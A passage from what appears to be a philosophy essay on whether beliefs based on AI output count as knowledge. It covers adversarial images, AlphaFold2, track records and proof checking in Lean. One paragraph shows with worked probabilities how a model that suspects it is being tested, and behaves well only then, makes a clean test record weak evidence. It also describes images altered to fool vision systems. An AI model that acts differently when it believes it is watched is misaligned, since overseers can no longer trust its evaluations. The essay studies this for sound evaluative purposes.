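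Pritchard could also appeal to the fact that language models usually select each word partly at random, with some words more probable than others. Suppose a wrong word has a one-in-a-million chance. If a lottery ticket could easily have won because only a few balls would have had to fall differently, then perhaps the model could easily have selected the wrong word, because only one random number would have had to be different. But this argument has the odd consequence that we could make the answer safe just by setting the model always to select the most probable word, though this would hardly change how often it is right. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to treat very improbable outcomes as remote possibilities, at least here.

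### Arguments from altered images

Pritchard's other evidence is that changes to an image too small for people to see can make a system describe it wrongly. In his talk "Is AI Safe for Knowledge?" at the UC Irvine conference, Nikolaj Pedersen drew on research into such images to argue that many true beliefs based on AI violate the safety condition and so are not knowledge.

This conclusion follows from the images alone only if a system could easily have received one of them. But researchers often have to search for changes that will fool a particular system, and Vandenburgh's example of the doctored X-ray shows that two almost identical images can belong to very different possible worlds. The argument also needs one of the broader versions of safety, as with the sticker on the stop sign, because an altered photograph of a panda is still a photograph of a panda.

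Pedersen's claim is about many beliefs, not all, and it may well be right where people have a reason to tamper with images.

### AlphaFold2

Scientists rely heavily on AlphaFold2, an opaque system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Inkeri Koskinen argues that opaque systems pose a special problem for science because scientists must be able to trust one another to take responsibility for their work, and nobody can take responsibility for everything a neural network has learned.

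In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann replies that AlphaFold2 is a counterexample to Koskinen's view. He argues that scientists need compelling evidence from tests that an opaque system is reliable in a given context, and need to be able to trust the researchers who ran those tests, but don't need to trust the system itself in Koskinen's sense. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) also rejects Koskinen's view, arguing that it overlooks how similar human opacity is to that of AI. A biologist can't fully explain what went on in a colleague's brain, but can still rely on the colleague's results.

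CASP, a regular competition, gave AlphaFold2 an unusually good test. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so a system can't succeed by memorizing the answers. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which lets scientists disregard the parts most likely to be wrong.

This shows that we may have no particular reason to think an opaque system's answers could easily have been false. It doesn't directly refute Pritchard, whose argument is about generative AI, not every neural network. Ortmann's phrase "for a given context" is also important. AlphaFold2 has a fairly clear purpose, and biologists can test it on a wide range of proteins. But people ask chatbots about almost anything, so a good record on one kind of question may be little evidence of accuracy on the next.

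### What a track record can show

A record of past results can be evidence of sensitivity even if nobody knows how the system works, but we need to know how often the system reports disease in healthy patients, not just its overall accuracy. Suppose it gives a negative report for each of 59 healthy patients, chosen at random from those we want to know about. If it wrongly reported disease in at least 5% of such patients, the probability of seeing no mistakes would be at most 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So this record would be reasonable evidence that the system meets Roush's threshold for that group.

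Whether Rule B meets the threshold depends on which group of patients is considered. It easily meets the threshold for the hospital's healthy patients as a whole, but it is wrong about every healthy patient on the ward. Anyone who looked at the ward's results separately would see the problem without knowing about the marker. But a hospital can divide its patients in thousands of ways, such as by age, scanner or doctor, and most of the groups will be too small to provide much evidence. An explanation that mentions the marker is useful because it suggests which group to look at.

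A hospital could also compare two films of the same person, one taken when they were ill and one when they were well. If the patient was in the same bed both times, rule B would report disease both times, since the marker would be on both films. Unlike an edited image, the healthy film is one the system could really have received. This comparison comes quite close to testing what the system would have reported if the patient had been healthy, though other things may also have changed between the films.

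A record of accuracy becomes less useful when circumstances change. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by looking for polarised light. This works well in nature, but oil polarises light more strongly than water, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck. No record of successful landings on ponds would have revealed the danger. Durán and Jongsma also note that a system called Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

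People can change the circumstances that make a system's predictions accurate by acting on those predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, which was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have taken away the treatment that made the predictions accurate. A system's record of accuracy may also not apply after a software update, because the new version may make different mistakes.

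A test record provides less evidence when the model suspects that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, didn't attack in the replayed cybersecurity scenario but often suspected a test. Suppose a badly behaved model does something harmful in 20% of the tests it doesn't suspect and in none of those it does. If it never suspects a test, the probability that it does no harm in 50 independent tests is about 0.000014, so a clean record is about 70,000 times more likely from a model that always behaves well. But if it suspects a test 90% of the time, it does harm in only 2% of tests, and the probability of a clean record rises to about 0.36. The same record is then less than three times as likely from the well-behaved model. More tests of the same kind would add evidence only slowly. It would be better to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or to monitor the model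 during ordinary use.

### Checking the answer itself

Sometimes we don't need to know whether a system is reliable because we can check its answer directly. If a system gives two numbers as factors of a large number, we can multiply them to check, whether it found them by a brilliant method or by guessing.

Mathematical proofs can work this way too. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, some with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

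When a model attempts many problems, even rare mistakes can matter. Suppose a model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. Of its 436 convincing proofs, 36 would be wrong, or about 8%. A mathematician who believed one of these proofs just because it looked convincing could easily have believed a false theorem instead.

Computers can catch such mistakes by checking proofs. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to check every step against the rules of logic. If a proof depends on a sign error, the step that contains the error doesn't follow, and the program rejects the proof. In the imaginary example, it would reject all 36 wrong proofs.

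If someone believes a theorem because Lean has accepted its proof, their belief is safe, even on the broader versions of safety, since they could not easily have come to believe a false theorem in the same way. They don't need to know how the model found the proof, and the model may have produced many bad proofs along the way. Their method is to believe what the checker accepts, and the checker accepts bad proofs only if it has a fault. Other people can look for such faults by checking the same proof with a different program.

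Sensitivity is less helpful here, because a true theorem could not have been false. But the checker would not have accepted the proof if it had contained a mistake, so running the checker counts as checking in the everyday sense. Reading a manuscript quickly and finding it plausible does not, since a reader could easily miss a wrong sign.

Someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that uses this kind of subtraction might be true in Lean even if the theorem its author had in mind is false. The checker can't detect this, because the proof does establish the theorem as written in the code. A mathematician has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.
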